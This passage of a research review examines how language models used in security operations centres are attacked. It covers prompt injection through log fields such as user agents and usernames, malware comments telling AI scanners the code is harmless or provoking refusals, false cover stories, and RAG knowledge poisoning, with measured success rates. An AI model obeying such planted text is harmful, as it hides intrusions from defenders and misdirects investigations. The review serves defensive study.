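These findings are compatible because the two procedures leave different decisions to the model. In CyberTeam, the model still chooses which tasks to perform and reasons within each one, whereas LEGION's playbooks don't let it run another search after an unexpected result. In the case of the stolen service account, a fixed playbook might check for sign-ins from new countries and find nothing, because the intruder was using a laptop inside the company. An agent with a required sequence of checks could notice the laptop and investigate it, but would still have to run a control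 query before reporting an empty result.

Agents also get help from tools that do part of the analysis. LEGION's standard tools include one that lists risky users and another that detects suspicious processes. When Amouyal and colleagues limited the agent to SQL queries and a threat-intelligence lookup, one design found 84% of attack events, down from 91%. The specialised tools helped somewhat, but they weren't the main reason for the high scores.

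Simbian's own tests suggest that breaking up the work can matter more. The company released an earlier ranking of models on alert investigation on 12 June 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Simbian Advances the AI Frontier With Industry’s First Benchmark for Measuring LLM* (2025). The models completed 61–67% of the tasks when Simbian's software divided each investigation into clearly defined steps, SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard* reports. Those models were older than the ones that failed the company's open hunt in 2026, so the age of the models can't explain the later failure. But the tasks and scoring also changed, and the earlier ranking promoted the software that divided the work.

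A test's prompt can give away much of the answer. In one prompt from *SecRespond* (2026), the agent gets alerts and a copy of a server's disk, learns that someone has compromised the server, and gets advice on which files and log events to examine. A prompt in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) asks the model to find data theft in a set of logs. The model may conclude that there was none, but it doesn't have to consider other kinds of attack. Both prompts are reasonable for an analyst who already has a strong suspicion, but they don't test whether the agent would have become suspicious on its own.

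Multiple-choice questions help models even more, because the correct answer is among the options. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises CyberSOCEval, a benchmark from Meta, for turning defenders' work into multiple-choice exams. The format makes scoring simple and repeatable, but analysts in a SOC have no list of answers to choose from. SIABench, by Majumdar and colleagues (2026), is closer to their daily work. Kassianik and colleagues describe it as combining alert triage with longer investigations of malware, phishing, computer forensics and logs.

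No experiment varies guidance, contamination, scoring and model generation one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap between 3.8% and 93.9%. A SOC can still test the effect of guidance on its own data by giving one agent the same simulated intrusion three times, first with no alert, then with an alert and finally with a specific question. Running the same agent on quiet periods would reveal its false alarms, and simulating a new attack would keep it from relying on memorised solutions.

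The models in these tests all date from before August 2026, and the rise in scores on ExCyTIn-Bench is a good reason to expect better results from newer ones. The tests also lack a good human baseline. Amouyal and colleagues are still comparing their agents with human analysts, who may well also mistake some harmless activity for an attack. The simulated intruders targeted companies and didn't plant text to mislead the investigating model, so the scores don't show how an agent would perform against an intruder who did.

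## Where an attacker can reach the pipeline

An attacker needs very little access to reach a language model in a SOC. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls at least one source of log entries, while the SIEM, the model and the analyst's computer are uncompromised. This attacker wants the model to follow an instruction in a log line, recommend action against a harmless machine, or reveal log contents in its reply. Action against a harmless machine can serve the attacker because disconnecting a payroll server does the same damage whether an intruder or the SOC does it. In a factory, a wrong action can also put people at risk.

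### Who can write to each input

Anyone who can send traffic to an organisation can write to its telemetry. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, assume an attacker who has no credentials or access to the internal network and only sends requests to public services. A web server records the address that a visitor requests and the user agent, a line of text in which the browser identifies itself. The visitor chooses both. In the 03:12 login, the intruder could have made one more failed attempt with a sentence in place of the username, and the server would have recorded the sentence. The server adds the time and the result, so those are harder to forge. *SecureCAI* (2026) also includes emails and malware samples as places where an attacker can put text, since a program's comments or metadata can hide text meant for the model.

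Anyone who can publish can add to public threat intelligence, including attackers. *AuthRank* (2025) lists false reports, altered indicators, misleading vulnerability data and harmful advice on fixes among the things an attacker can add to open feeds. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "passive poisoning", because the attacker posts a text and waits for the target's software to collect it. Getting a false advisory onto a vendor's own website is much harder than posting one on a forum, so the risk depends on which sources the software uses. Attackers can sometimes identify those sources by reading the system's public documentation, or by questioning the system and looking for references in its answers, according to MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*. Citations that help an analyst check an answer can therefore also show an attacker which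 sources the software uses.

Tampering with a collection of internal documents normally requires an insider or a compromised account. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists insiders and failures of the surrounding infrastructure among the ways a RAG system's data can be altered. But outside text also gets into internal collections. If the knowledge base includes a shared mailbox, anyone who can email that mailbox can add a document.

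Attackers can also plant text in past cases. If an analyst closes a ticket that quotes a log line containing an attacker's text, that text may enter the knowledge base even though the attacker never had an account. Wrong verdicts can spread this way too. If the model labels an intrusion benign and nobody corrects it, the software may retrieve that case as a precedent when a similar alert arrives.

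Suppliers write the remaining inputs, including tool descriptions, which become part of the agent's prompt. NIST (2025) counts third-party plugins and models among the supply-chain risks of AI systems, and warns that an attacker can offer a model with a hidden backdoor that may survive the customer's further training. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) examines this risk for alert handling, but only with synthetic alerts that all have the same structure. Compromising a supplier is probably the hardest of these routes, though it could reach many SOCs at once.

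Some attacks require permission to question the assistant, or a copy of its stored vectors, rather than the ability to write to an input. The table includes these routes too.

| Entry point | Access needed | Main attack class | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry, emails and malware samples | Sending traffic, mail or files | Prompt injection | The model labels an attack benign or omits it from a summary |
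| Public threat intelligence | Publishing where the software collects | Knowledge poisoning, prompt injection, retrieval manipulation | The team leaves a flaw unpatched or blocks a harmless address |
| Internal documents | An insider or a compromised account | Knowledge poisoning | An intruder's account appears on a list of approved exceptions |
| Past cases | As above, or log text that an analyst copies into a case | Knowledge poisoning, prompt injection | The model repeats an earlier wrong verdict |
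| Tool descriptions | A supplier's access | Prompt injection | An agent chooses the wrong tool or sends data to an outsider |
| Models and other software components | A supplier's access | Model poisoning | A trigger phrase sets off wrong labels |
| Questions to the assistant | A user account, possibly stolen | Extraction, membership inference | An intruder learns what the SOC knows |
| Stored vectors | A copy of the index | Embedding inversion | An intruder reconstructs confidential text |
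| Any text the model reads | As for that input | Availability attack | The assistant stalls, refuses to answer or runs up costs |

### What each class damages

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by whether they damage integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity attacks make the system produce wrong results or take wrong actions. Prompt injection does this with instructions, and knowledge poisoning does it with false or manipulative documents. Retrieval manipulation changes which documents the search returns, for example by altering the question or tampering with the embedding model. Any of these methods could lead a model to label an intrusion benign, so suppression isn't a separate class.

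Confidentiality attacks reveal protected information. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, define the two main kinds formally:

- In extraction, the answer *y* contains a passage *s* from the sensitive part of the knowledge base. Their strict definition requires the exact words, but they also describe a looser test that counts any answer sufficiently similar to a retrieved document.
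- In membership inference, the attacker has a particular document and tries to work out from the system's answers whether the knowledge base contains it. The definition works like a coin toss. Half the time the document is in the knowledge base and half the time it isn't, and a system protects membership if the attacker can do almost no better than guessing.

Revealing whether the knowledge base contains a particular document can matter in a SOC. An intruder with a stolen employee account could question the assistant and change tools if the answers suggest that the knowledge base contains a report on their malware. Embedding inversion instead reconstructs the original text from the stored vectors, so a team should treat a leaked index much like a leaked document collection.

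Availability attacks stop the system from giving useful answers in time. NIST's examples include planted instructions to do a slow task before answering and planted instructions not to use the search function. A single attack can do several kinds of damage. For example, an injected instruction that leads an agent to disconnect the payroll server violates both the agent's integrity and the server's availability.

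### Instructions and false evidence

In prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to the text a model reads. This works because the model receives data and instructions in a single sequence of text, a flaw that NIST compares to the one behind SQL injection. In knowledge poisoning, the attacker supplies false evidence instead, so the attack doesn't depend on that flaw. The model works as intended, answering from the documents it has received, but one of them is false.

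Many real documents could contain both false claims and instructions aimed at a model, and a defence against one can leave the other intact. For example, a public write-up about a new flaw in a file-transfer server might falsely claim that version 8 is safe and also instruct any AI assistant reading the page to close alerts about the flaw. A model that never obeyed instructions in retrieved text might still tell an analyst that version 8 needs no update, while a model that checked every factual claim but obeyed instructions would reject the false claim and still close the alerts.

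ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses one heading, *RAG Poisoning*, for planted content that may include false information, prompt injections or false entries. This makes sense for a catalogue of attackers' methods, because planting the document takes the same steps in each case. NIST uses "data poisoning" for attacks on a model's training data, so two reports about "poisoning" may describe quite different attacks.

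Some text is hard to classify as either a command or a false claim. An attacker might write in a log field that an administrator has already approved the activity. This is a false statement, but it is meant to make the model defer to an authority, and Pandey and Bhujang classify it as prompt injection. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes another borderline case, in which part of one document imitates the format of a separate search result. The model may then treat the attacker's text as a second source that agrees with the first. This misleads the model about where the text came from, and it may work without a command or a false claim about the outside world.

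### A formal definition of poisoning

Let *D* be the original knowledge base and *D*_poi the documents an attacker adds. Arzanipour and colleagues write the poisoned knowledge base as

D′ = D ∪ D_poi

The symbol ∪ means that D′ contains everything in either set. For a question *q\**, they count the attack as successful if

R(q\*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅

Here *R* is the retriever, which returns the top *k* documents, and ∩ selects those that also belong to *D*_poi. The condition holds when at least one planted document is among the results.

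In the earlier cosine similarity example, the question's vector was (2, 1, 2), and the top two texts were a past case (0.95) and a threat report (0.89). Suppose an attacker adds a document with the vector (4, 4, 7). Its length is 9, so its score is 26 / (3 × 9) ≈ 0.96. It now ranks first and pushes the threat report out of the top two, so the model receives a false document in place of a true one that might have contradicted it.

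*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of success. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer in advance, and the attack succeeds only if the model gives that answer. The search must therefore retrieve the planted document, and the document must lead the model to give the chosen answer. If the model reads the document but doesn't give that answer, the attack counts as a success under the first definition but not under this one. Success rates based on different definitions aren't comparable.

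Neither definition requires the attacker to control the retriever, the model or the user's question. Zou and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't read the knowledge base or query the model. *Confundo* (2026) restricts the attacker further, to someone who knows nothing about the system and can only prepare documents for it to collect. *D*_poi can be as small as one document, as in the attacks that *DenialRAG* (2026) studies.

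An attacker has to guess what people will ask, which is fairly easy in security because many analysts will search for a new vulnerability by its CVE number. An attacker's document containing that number would also get the bonus for exact CVE matches, which helped most in Borah's tests. Attackers may also know more about the retriever than the team expects, since anyone can download a public embedding model and test documents against it.

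The formula D ∪ D_poi covers only additions. An insider could also edit a playbook or delete the record of a past intrusion, leaving no planted document for a filter to find. A fuller definition would first subtract the documents the attacker removes, then add the new ones.

### Two ways to divide the pipeline

Recent surveys classify some of these attacks differently. Mu and colleagues sort them by the component under attack: the construction of the vector database, the retriever or the generator. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the point at which the attacker first acts. Its four categories are poisoning before retrieval, manipulation of the retrieval, exploitation of the retrieved text, and extraction of private knowledge.

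| Attack | Mu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False document in the knowledge base | Database construction | Before retrieval |
| Instruction in a retrieved document | Database construction | Retrieved text, or before retrieval if the attack starts by planting the document |
| Membership inference | Generator | Extraction |

Mu and colleagues classify some papers differently than Xu and colleagues do. For example, FlippedRAG changes the opinions in a system's answers by altering documents so that they rank higher. Mu and colleagues treat it as an adversarial attack, a type they place at the retriever, while Xu and colleagues classify it as poisoning before retrieval because the attacker starts by changing documents.

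The second scheme is more useful to a SOC deciding where to add controls. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu's survey, 42 describe attacks that begin before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers concentrate on that stage, for example by recording where documents came from. Most defences act later, when the false document is already in the knowledge base. The counts depend on which papers the researchers selected and don't measure how often attacks occur. They also make research on injection look rarer than it is. Only one attack paper falls under exploitation of the retrieved text, partly because Xu and colleagues count attacks that plant instructions in a knowledge base under the earlier stage.

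### What is different about security tools

Attackers write some of the evidence that a security tool has to examine. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single web request can contain both an attempted break-in and an instruction for the model to ignore it. The attacker needs no extra step to deliver the instruction, because the server records the request anyway. A SOC can't discard a suspicious log line the way a shopping assistant could discard a suspicious page, because the line may be its only record of the attack. But honest visitors rarely address an AI model in a username, so defenders could use an ordinary detection rule to raise an alert on such text.

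Security teams also need new information before anyone has had time to check it. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) describes the period just after a vulnerability becomes public, when blog posts and code repositories may be the only sources and the vendor hasn't yet published a fix. At that point, there is little to contradict a false write-up. Each false write-up in the study took 30 to 60 minutes to produce. Checking is harder to scale, because with about 130 new vulnerabilities a day, spending ten minutes on one document for each would take nearly 22 hours of work a day. Waiting a week for better sources would reduce the risk of poisoning, but attackers may already be using the flaw by then.

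*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that designers of RAG systems have prepared for hostile questions from users when they should also have prepared for hostile documents, which can reach an agent without any action by a user. A SOC has to prepare for both, because its stored data is unusually valuable to an intruder. MITRE's *RAG Databases* notes that a RAG database can contain most of an organisation's internal documents. In a SOC, these may include network diagrams, unpatched flaws and the exceptions built into detection rules. The company mentioned earlier forwarded logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers. An intruder who got its assistant to name the other two would know where to sign in without leaving a trace in the SIEM.

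## Prompt injection through logs and other evidence

Telemetry is the easiest route for an attacker into a SOC's language model, because one web request or failed login is enough to put text in the logs it reads. If the model only labels alerts and writes summaries, injected text can only change its conclusions, though that may be enough to hide an intrusion. If the model is an agent that can also run commands, the attacker may be able to make it run harmful ones.

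### From a browser identifier to a wrong verdict

Suppose an attacker tries to slip a database command into the search box on a company's website. The attacker also adds a sentence to the browser's user agent, claiming that the SOC has approved this traffic as a test. The sentence reaches the model in five steps:

1. The web server, or a firewall in front of it, writes a log line. It adds the time and the sender's address itself but copies the user agent as it arrived. Blocking the request doesn't help, because firewalls also log what they block, and SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes an attack that uses such entries.
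2. A parser splits the line into fields, and the SIEM stores the sentence under a name such as `user_agent`. The parser may shorten the value or alter its punctuation. The SIEM treats the sentence as searchable text, so it does nothing at this stage.
3. A detection rule matches the database command and raises an alert. The attempted break-in therefore selects the log line for the model.
4. The triage software copies the stored record into the prompt.
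5. The model generates the label "benign" and gives the approved test as its reason.

In step 4, the record might look like this, with descriptions in place of the attacker's text:

```
time:        02:47:10
source_ip:   203.0.113.7
path:        /search?q=[database command]
status:      403
user_agent:  Mozilla/5.0 [claim that the SOC approved this test]
```

An experienced analyst would ignore the claim because they know the visitor wrote everything in the last field, but nothing in the software forces the model to ignore it.

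Delivering the injection takes the attacker no extra work because the request that carries it was already part of the attack, and a scanning tool can add the same sentence to thousands of requests. The attacker's main difficulty is finding out which wording works, because the model's answer goes to the SOC.

### Which fields carry the text through

Injected text has to survive logging and parsing before it can affect the model. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a researcher at the security company LevelBlue tested this with three common services, placing the text in a browser's user agent, the username for a failed SSH login (SSH is a service for controlling a computer remotely), and a failed Windows login. A different, unnamed model summarised each log entry. All three summaries gave a false source address that the attacker had chosen, and the Windows summary also named a payroll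 workstation as the source. An analyst might then investigate that workstation while the real attack continued elsewhere.

The Windows test also showed that documented length limits can be wrong. The researcher had read that usernames could have at most 20 characters, but Windows recorded all 120 characters of a test username and another 120 in the domain field. Microsoft decided this didn't need an immediate fix. The models followed the injected instructions even though underscores replaced most of the spaces.

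Each demonstration is a single example with one log entry and a short prompt that gave no warning about hostile text. They show that the attack can work but not how often it does. A false address is fairly easy to guard against, because the SIEM stores the real one in a separate field and ordinary software can print it next to the summary.

A company's production SIEM may drop or rewrite more text than these small set-ups did. Two posters at DEF CON 34, the 2026 edition of a large hacking conference, come closer to real conditions. In *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour catalogued the fields that keep an attacker's text intact on the way into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each field reached the agents built on that SIEM and influenced their conclusions. In *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson built a representative triage agent and changed only one piece of evidence per trial. Changing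 a single field could reverse the agent's verdict while its written reasoning stayed coherent, so an analyst reading it might not notice anything wrong. Wilson therefore recommends that SOCs start by monitoring alerts that an agent closes without notifying anyone. Neither poster's abstract gives success rates, so measurements have to come from simpler experiments.

### Four kinds of injected text and four defences

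*Poisoning the Watchtower*, by Pandey and Bhujang, has the most detailed measurements. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on synthetic logs whose fields and attack types follow two public datasets. Each condition used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious. The attacks included SQL injection, the use of stolen passwords, and DNS tunnelling, which hides data in lookups of domain names. Software added the injected text to each malicious log, in a field chosen at random from those an attacker can write to. The model then classified the log, summarised it or recommended a response.

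The researchers compared four kinds of text:

- A direct override tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and call the log benign.
- A claim of authority poses as a note from a SOC administrator or team leader.
- Imitated structure copies the formatting around the log, for example with a false end marker followed by a finished verdict.
- Obfuscated text is an override with a label that suggests encoded data. The researchers didn't actually encode it, so the test is poor evidence about instructions that a model would have to decode.

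They tried each one against four prompt designs. The naive design puts the log into the prompt as plain text. The structured design puts tags around each field and warns the model that field values are untrusted data. The sanitised design adds a filter that replaces suspicious phrases. The constrained design drops the filter but limits the model's output to a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences.

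In the classification task, an attack succeeds if the model labels the malicious log benign. In the response task, it succeeds if the model recommends no action or discourages escalation. A summary counts as corrupted if it accepts the injected instruction, omits the attack or concludes that the activity was benign when the log shows otherwise.

| Injected text and task | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
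|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override, classification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct override, summary | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Direct override, response | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Claim of authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Claim of authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Claim of authority, response | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure, classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
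| Imitated structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure, response | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Obfuscated text, all tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never changed a classification, probably because developers train models to resist that familiar phrase. The study has no condition without injected text, but GPT-4o-mini labelled none of the logs with overrides benign, so it could evidently recognise the attacks. The 68% success rate for claims of authority, about 82 of 120 logs, is therefore due to the claims.

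Summaries were the most vulnerable. Imitated structure corrupted 96% of them under the naive design, although the researchers counted none with an explicit benign label. Instead, the model left out the attack, described it more mildly or concluded that no action was necessary. Software that searches the output for the word "benign" could miss nearly all of these. However, the researchers must be using a narrow definition of an explicit label, because their example of a corrupted summary says that the log entry "has been classified as benign".

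A model makes more decisions when it writes a summary than when it assigns a label, because it has to choose which evidence to mention and how strongly to word it. Analysts who use the model as a research assistant depend on these choices.

The average success rate understates the remaining risk, because it includes obfuscated text, which never worked, and overrides, which rarely did. An attacker who has read the study would use only the two effective kinds of text, for which the average fell from about 51% under the naive design to about 24% under the constrained one. The best defence depends on the attack and the task. For summaries, the filter worked better than fixed answers against imitated structure, but worse against claims of authority.

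### Why fixed answers can backfire

In classification, attacks that claimed authority succeeded 33% of the time against the constrained design (about 40 logs) and 15% of the time against structured prompting (about 18 logs). The difference is too large to attribute to chance. It is surprising because the constrained design uses the same tags and warning as structured prompting and adds a restriction.

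Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies only to the output. By then, the false claim has already changed how much weight the model gives to the evidence of an attack. With free text, the model could write that the request looks like SQL injection but that, according to a note, the SOC approved it. When it is limited to a single label, deference to the supposed administrator can lead it to choose "benign".

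The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Structured prompting also lets the claim reach the model, so only the limited choice of answers can explain the difference between the two designs. The researchers call this a binary choice, but they describe a design with three labels, including "suspicious", which would have given an uncertain model a middle option. An experiment that varied the number of labels could show whether the explanation is right.

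The study has other limits. Real logs contain truncated values and product-specific fields that could make injection harder or easier. GPT-4o-mini processed each log by itself, whereas an investigator normally has several related events that could contradict a false claim. The results also omit how many harmless logs each design wrongly flagged, so a defence may look good partly because it makes the model flag logs indiscriminately.

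Results for one small model from 2024 may not hold for current ones. For example, Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious logs under the naive design, but the real figure was zero.

### How the number of logs and the analyst's request matter

In a RAG system, the injected text has to be among the retrieved chunks to have any effect. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tests this with a tool that retrieves logs and summarises them. The text was again in the user agent, but it tried to make the summary direct its readers to an attacker's email address. The researchers ran five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, 2,250 times in total. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs, with large differences between set-ups:

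| Injected log entries | 10 logs | 50 logs | 100 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain entry | 60.4% | 0% | 0%, not retrieved |
| One entry disguised as a security event | 55.6% | 0%, not retrieved | 0% |
| Several copies | 13.6% | 14.0% | 1.2% |

Two of the zeros occurred because the search never returned the injected entry, so they don't show that the models resisted it. In the other two, the models received the entry every time but didn't follow it, perhaps because the surrounding logs made it less prominent. Repeating the entry made the attack less effective when there were only 10 logs, possibly because the copies looked like noise.

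The attack worked best when the model was given only a few records, and an analyst investigating an alert narrows the search to a few suspicious ones, so a large SIEM isn't necessarily safe. Results also varied widely between models. Averaged over all set-ups, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the injected text in 26.4% of runs and Phi-3 Mini in 2.4%. A low rate can mean that a model follows instructions poorly in general, so it doesn't necessarily make the model a good choice for a SOC.

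The wording of the analyst's request can matter just as much. *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a 2026 Black Hat Asia talk by Nakajima, tested an agent that investigates computers through Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines. In the test, an attacker who already controls one Windows computer creates a scheduled task, a command that Windows runs at set times. The task's text imitates the brackets that mark the end of a tool result, so the rest looks like a separate message from an administrator.

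One version of the attack told the agent to report that it had found no threat. Another made it accuse a legitimate task that updates Microsoft's browser, which could send the investigation in the wrong direction. Nakajima also used the method to make the agent run commands, but measured success rates only for the version that hides the threat, with 50 trials for each combination of model and request:

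| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps and JSON answer | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual question | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The most detailed request required an answer in JSON, a text format with named fields, giving a yes-or-no judgement, a confidence figure, reasons and a list of suspicious items. Nakajima credits this format for the low success rates. But the request also included steps to follow and signs of an attack to look for, which may have helped on their own. The injected text called for a plain sentence that didn't fit any of the fields. An attacker who guessed the format could write an answer to match it, but Nakajima didn't report results for that case.

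This may explain why fixed answers appear to work well here but poorly against the claims of authority in Pandey and Bhujang's study. A strict format can keep the attacker's wording out of the answer, but the model can still choose the verdict the attacker wants from the permitted options. Asking for specific reasons probably helps too, because the model has to go back to the evidence to give them. Even so, no successful attacks in 50 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

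### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Malware authors have started using the same idea, since many security products now pass suspicious files to a language model. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early case, an unfinished program called Skynet that someone uploaded to a public scanning service in June 2025. It contained a clumsy prompt instructing the model to disregard its earlier instructions and report no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored the prompt and continued their analysis.

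Other attackers write in their code that it is harmless. The security company Koi found a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, in which the attacker had included an unused line of text claiming that the code was legitimate and tested. The package stole passwords and other secrets from developers' computers, and people had downloaded it nearly 17,000 times. Koi doesn't know whether the text ever misled a scanner. The downloads aren't evidence that it did, because npm left the package online even after a security project identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024.

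*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco's research group Talos, traces four malware families that contain text aimed at AI tools. The families comprise 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026, which is very few for malware. The earliest is FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment saying that AI tools needn't analyse it because it only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, at least four other groups or individuals copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts.

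Such copying shows that the comment is easy to add, but not that it works. In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. He also notes that the text has to be readable to affect the model, so defenders can search for it.

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found scripts with thousands of lines assuring AI systems that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) tested seven models in 18,400 calls, using 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, with similar notices added. With up to 20 notices, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. A thousand notices often had the opposite effect, because some models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud.

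Cloudflare attributes much of the effect to how much of the file the notices occupy. Average detection was 67% without notices, 53% when they made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. But file size could explain part of this pattern, because notices are more likely to fall below 1% in a large file. The models caught nearly all malicious files under 500 kilobytes, but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the notices. Hiding malicious code in a large amount of harmless code was therefore more effective than adding notices addressed to the model.

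### Text that makes the model refuse

Some attackers now try to prevent a verdict instead of seeking a benign one. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes an npm package from the Shai-Hulud campaign, a series of attacks that spread through software packages. A file in the package begins with text about classified weapons documents, a subject AI companies train their systems to refuse to discuss, followed by the malicious code.

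Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, gave this file to several assistants in June 2026. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis every time, in the chat window, the API and a coding agent. Gemini found the malware in its chat window, but its API blocked the response. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen identified both the malicious code and the planted text.

In some cases, Cohen could see a correct analysis forming before a separate safety filter replaced it with a refusal, so the blocked models weren't necessarily fooled. The danger comes from scanning software that treats a missing answer as a clean result. A simple remedy is for the software to send every refused file to a person or another type of scanner. An ordinary rule could also have caught this package, because the package ran code during installation although it was supposed to contain only type definitions.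 The tests cover one file and particular settings at one time, and companies change their filters.

The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used a similar trick against a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a request for help building a nuclear weapon, written as a comment in one of the group's scripts. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), the group usually targets transport and energy organisations and passes access to some of them to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The comment suggests UAC-0099 expected an AI scanner, but it doesn't show that the trick disabled any scanner.

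SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes malware that the company links to North Korea with high confidence. The malware carries a more elaborate prompt injection made up of 38 false system messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* explains that these messages report expired access tokens, memory errors and disk errors so that an agent might treat its own tools as broken and stop. An analyst might easily mistake the stopped analysis for a technical fault and run it again.

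### Cover stories against newer models

The best evidence on newer models comes from malware files, and it suggests that a believable explanation is more dangerous than a direct instruction. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a section to malicious Windows programs. The section never runs, but it presents the program as part of a well-known security product and explains suspicious abilities, such as capturing the screen, as normal functions of that product. The program's behaviour stays the same, and the analysing model still receives the original evidence.

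Without the security-product story, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of 50 malicious programs malicious. With it, the model labelled 30 of those 35 benign. Direct overrides in the same place changed none of the verdicts. The effect depended heavily on the story's content. An early version of the security-product story, which gave a reason for each suspicious feature, turned 83% of the verdicts benign, compared with 51% for a claim of authorised security testing and 40% for a claim that the program was an academic sample.

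GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled none of the 35 programs benign, but they gave 71% and 43% of them a verdict less serious than "malicious". Choi and colleagues call these downgrades, which probably overstates the effect. They selected the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, so the 71% includes any program that GPT-5.5 Pro had considered only suspicious even without the story. GPT-5.5 Pro labelled nine programs in the study "suspicious" both with and without the story. If all nine were among the 35, its actual downgrade rate would be 46%. A lower label could still help the attacker, because a SOC normally handles the most serious alerts first.

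The story worked less well for Linux malware, much of which attacks small internet-connected devices and doesn't resemble a security product. Gemini labelled 16 of 40 Linux malware programs benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro rated only one below "malicious" and Claude rated three below it.

Because the story is false evidence rather than a command, the researchers tried a prompt that told Gemini that an attacker controlled all text in the file and that it should verify any claims. Benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 of the 35 programs, so the prompt stopped only about half of the successful attacks. The test used only malicious programs, so it is unclear how often the sceptical prompt would flag genuine security software, which often contains descriptions similar to the false ones. Ordinary software can help by checking whether the named company signed the program.

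## Poisoning the knowledge the system retrieves

The cover stories in the ALIBI tests were false evidence inside the malware. Knowledge poisoning puts the false evidence in a document that a security tool retrieves as background, such as a write-up of a new vulnerability. The logs stay accurate, but the model interprets them using a false account of the attack.

### Two conditions for a planted document

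Zou and colleagues identify two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition requires the planted document to rank among the top *k* texts for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to produce the attacker's answer when given that document.

The two conditions can conflict. No text resembles a question more than the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. Suppose an analyst asks whether a new flaw affects version 8 of a file-transfer server, and the attacker wants the model to answer "no". The software retrieves three texts. The knowledge base already holds a vendor advisory with a similarity of 0.86, a news article with 0.81 and a forum thread with 0.77. The table shows what happens if the attacker adds a single text (all the scores are invented):

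| Planted text | Similarity | Rank | Retrieved? | Supports "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.00 | 1 | Yes | No |
| The false claim alone | 0.74 | 4 | No | Yes |
| The question followed by the false claim | 0.90 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Only the third text meets both conditions. The model still receives the advisory and the news article, and may base its answer on them instead. If the attacker plants three versions that all score above 0.86, those versions fill all three places and the model receives no other retrieved text.

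A poisoning attack works only if the software retrieves the planted text and the model then bases its answer on it. If the software retrieves the text for 80% of target questions and the model uses it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. A study that reports only the 80% retrieval rate makes the attack look twice as effective as it is.

### From fake threat reports to PoisonedRAG

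Researchers worried about false threat intelligence well before RAG became common. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) examines systems that collect reports of new vulnerabilities from informal public sources, where such news often appears first. An attacker could publish a false report, or contradict a true one to lower the system's confidence in it. Casting doubt on a true report may be enough to delay a response, even if the attacker offers no convincing alternative.

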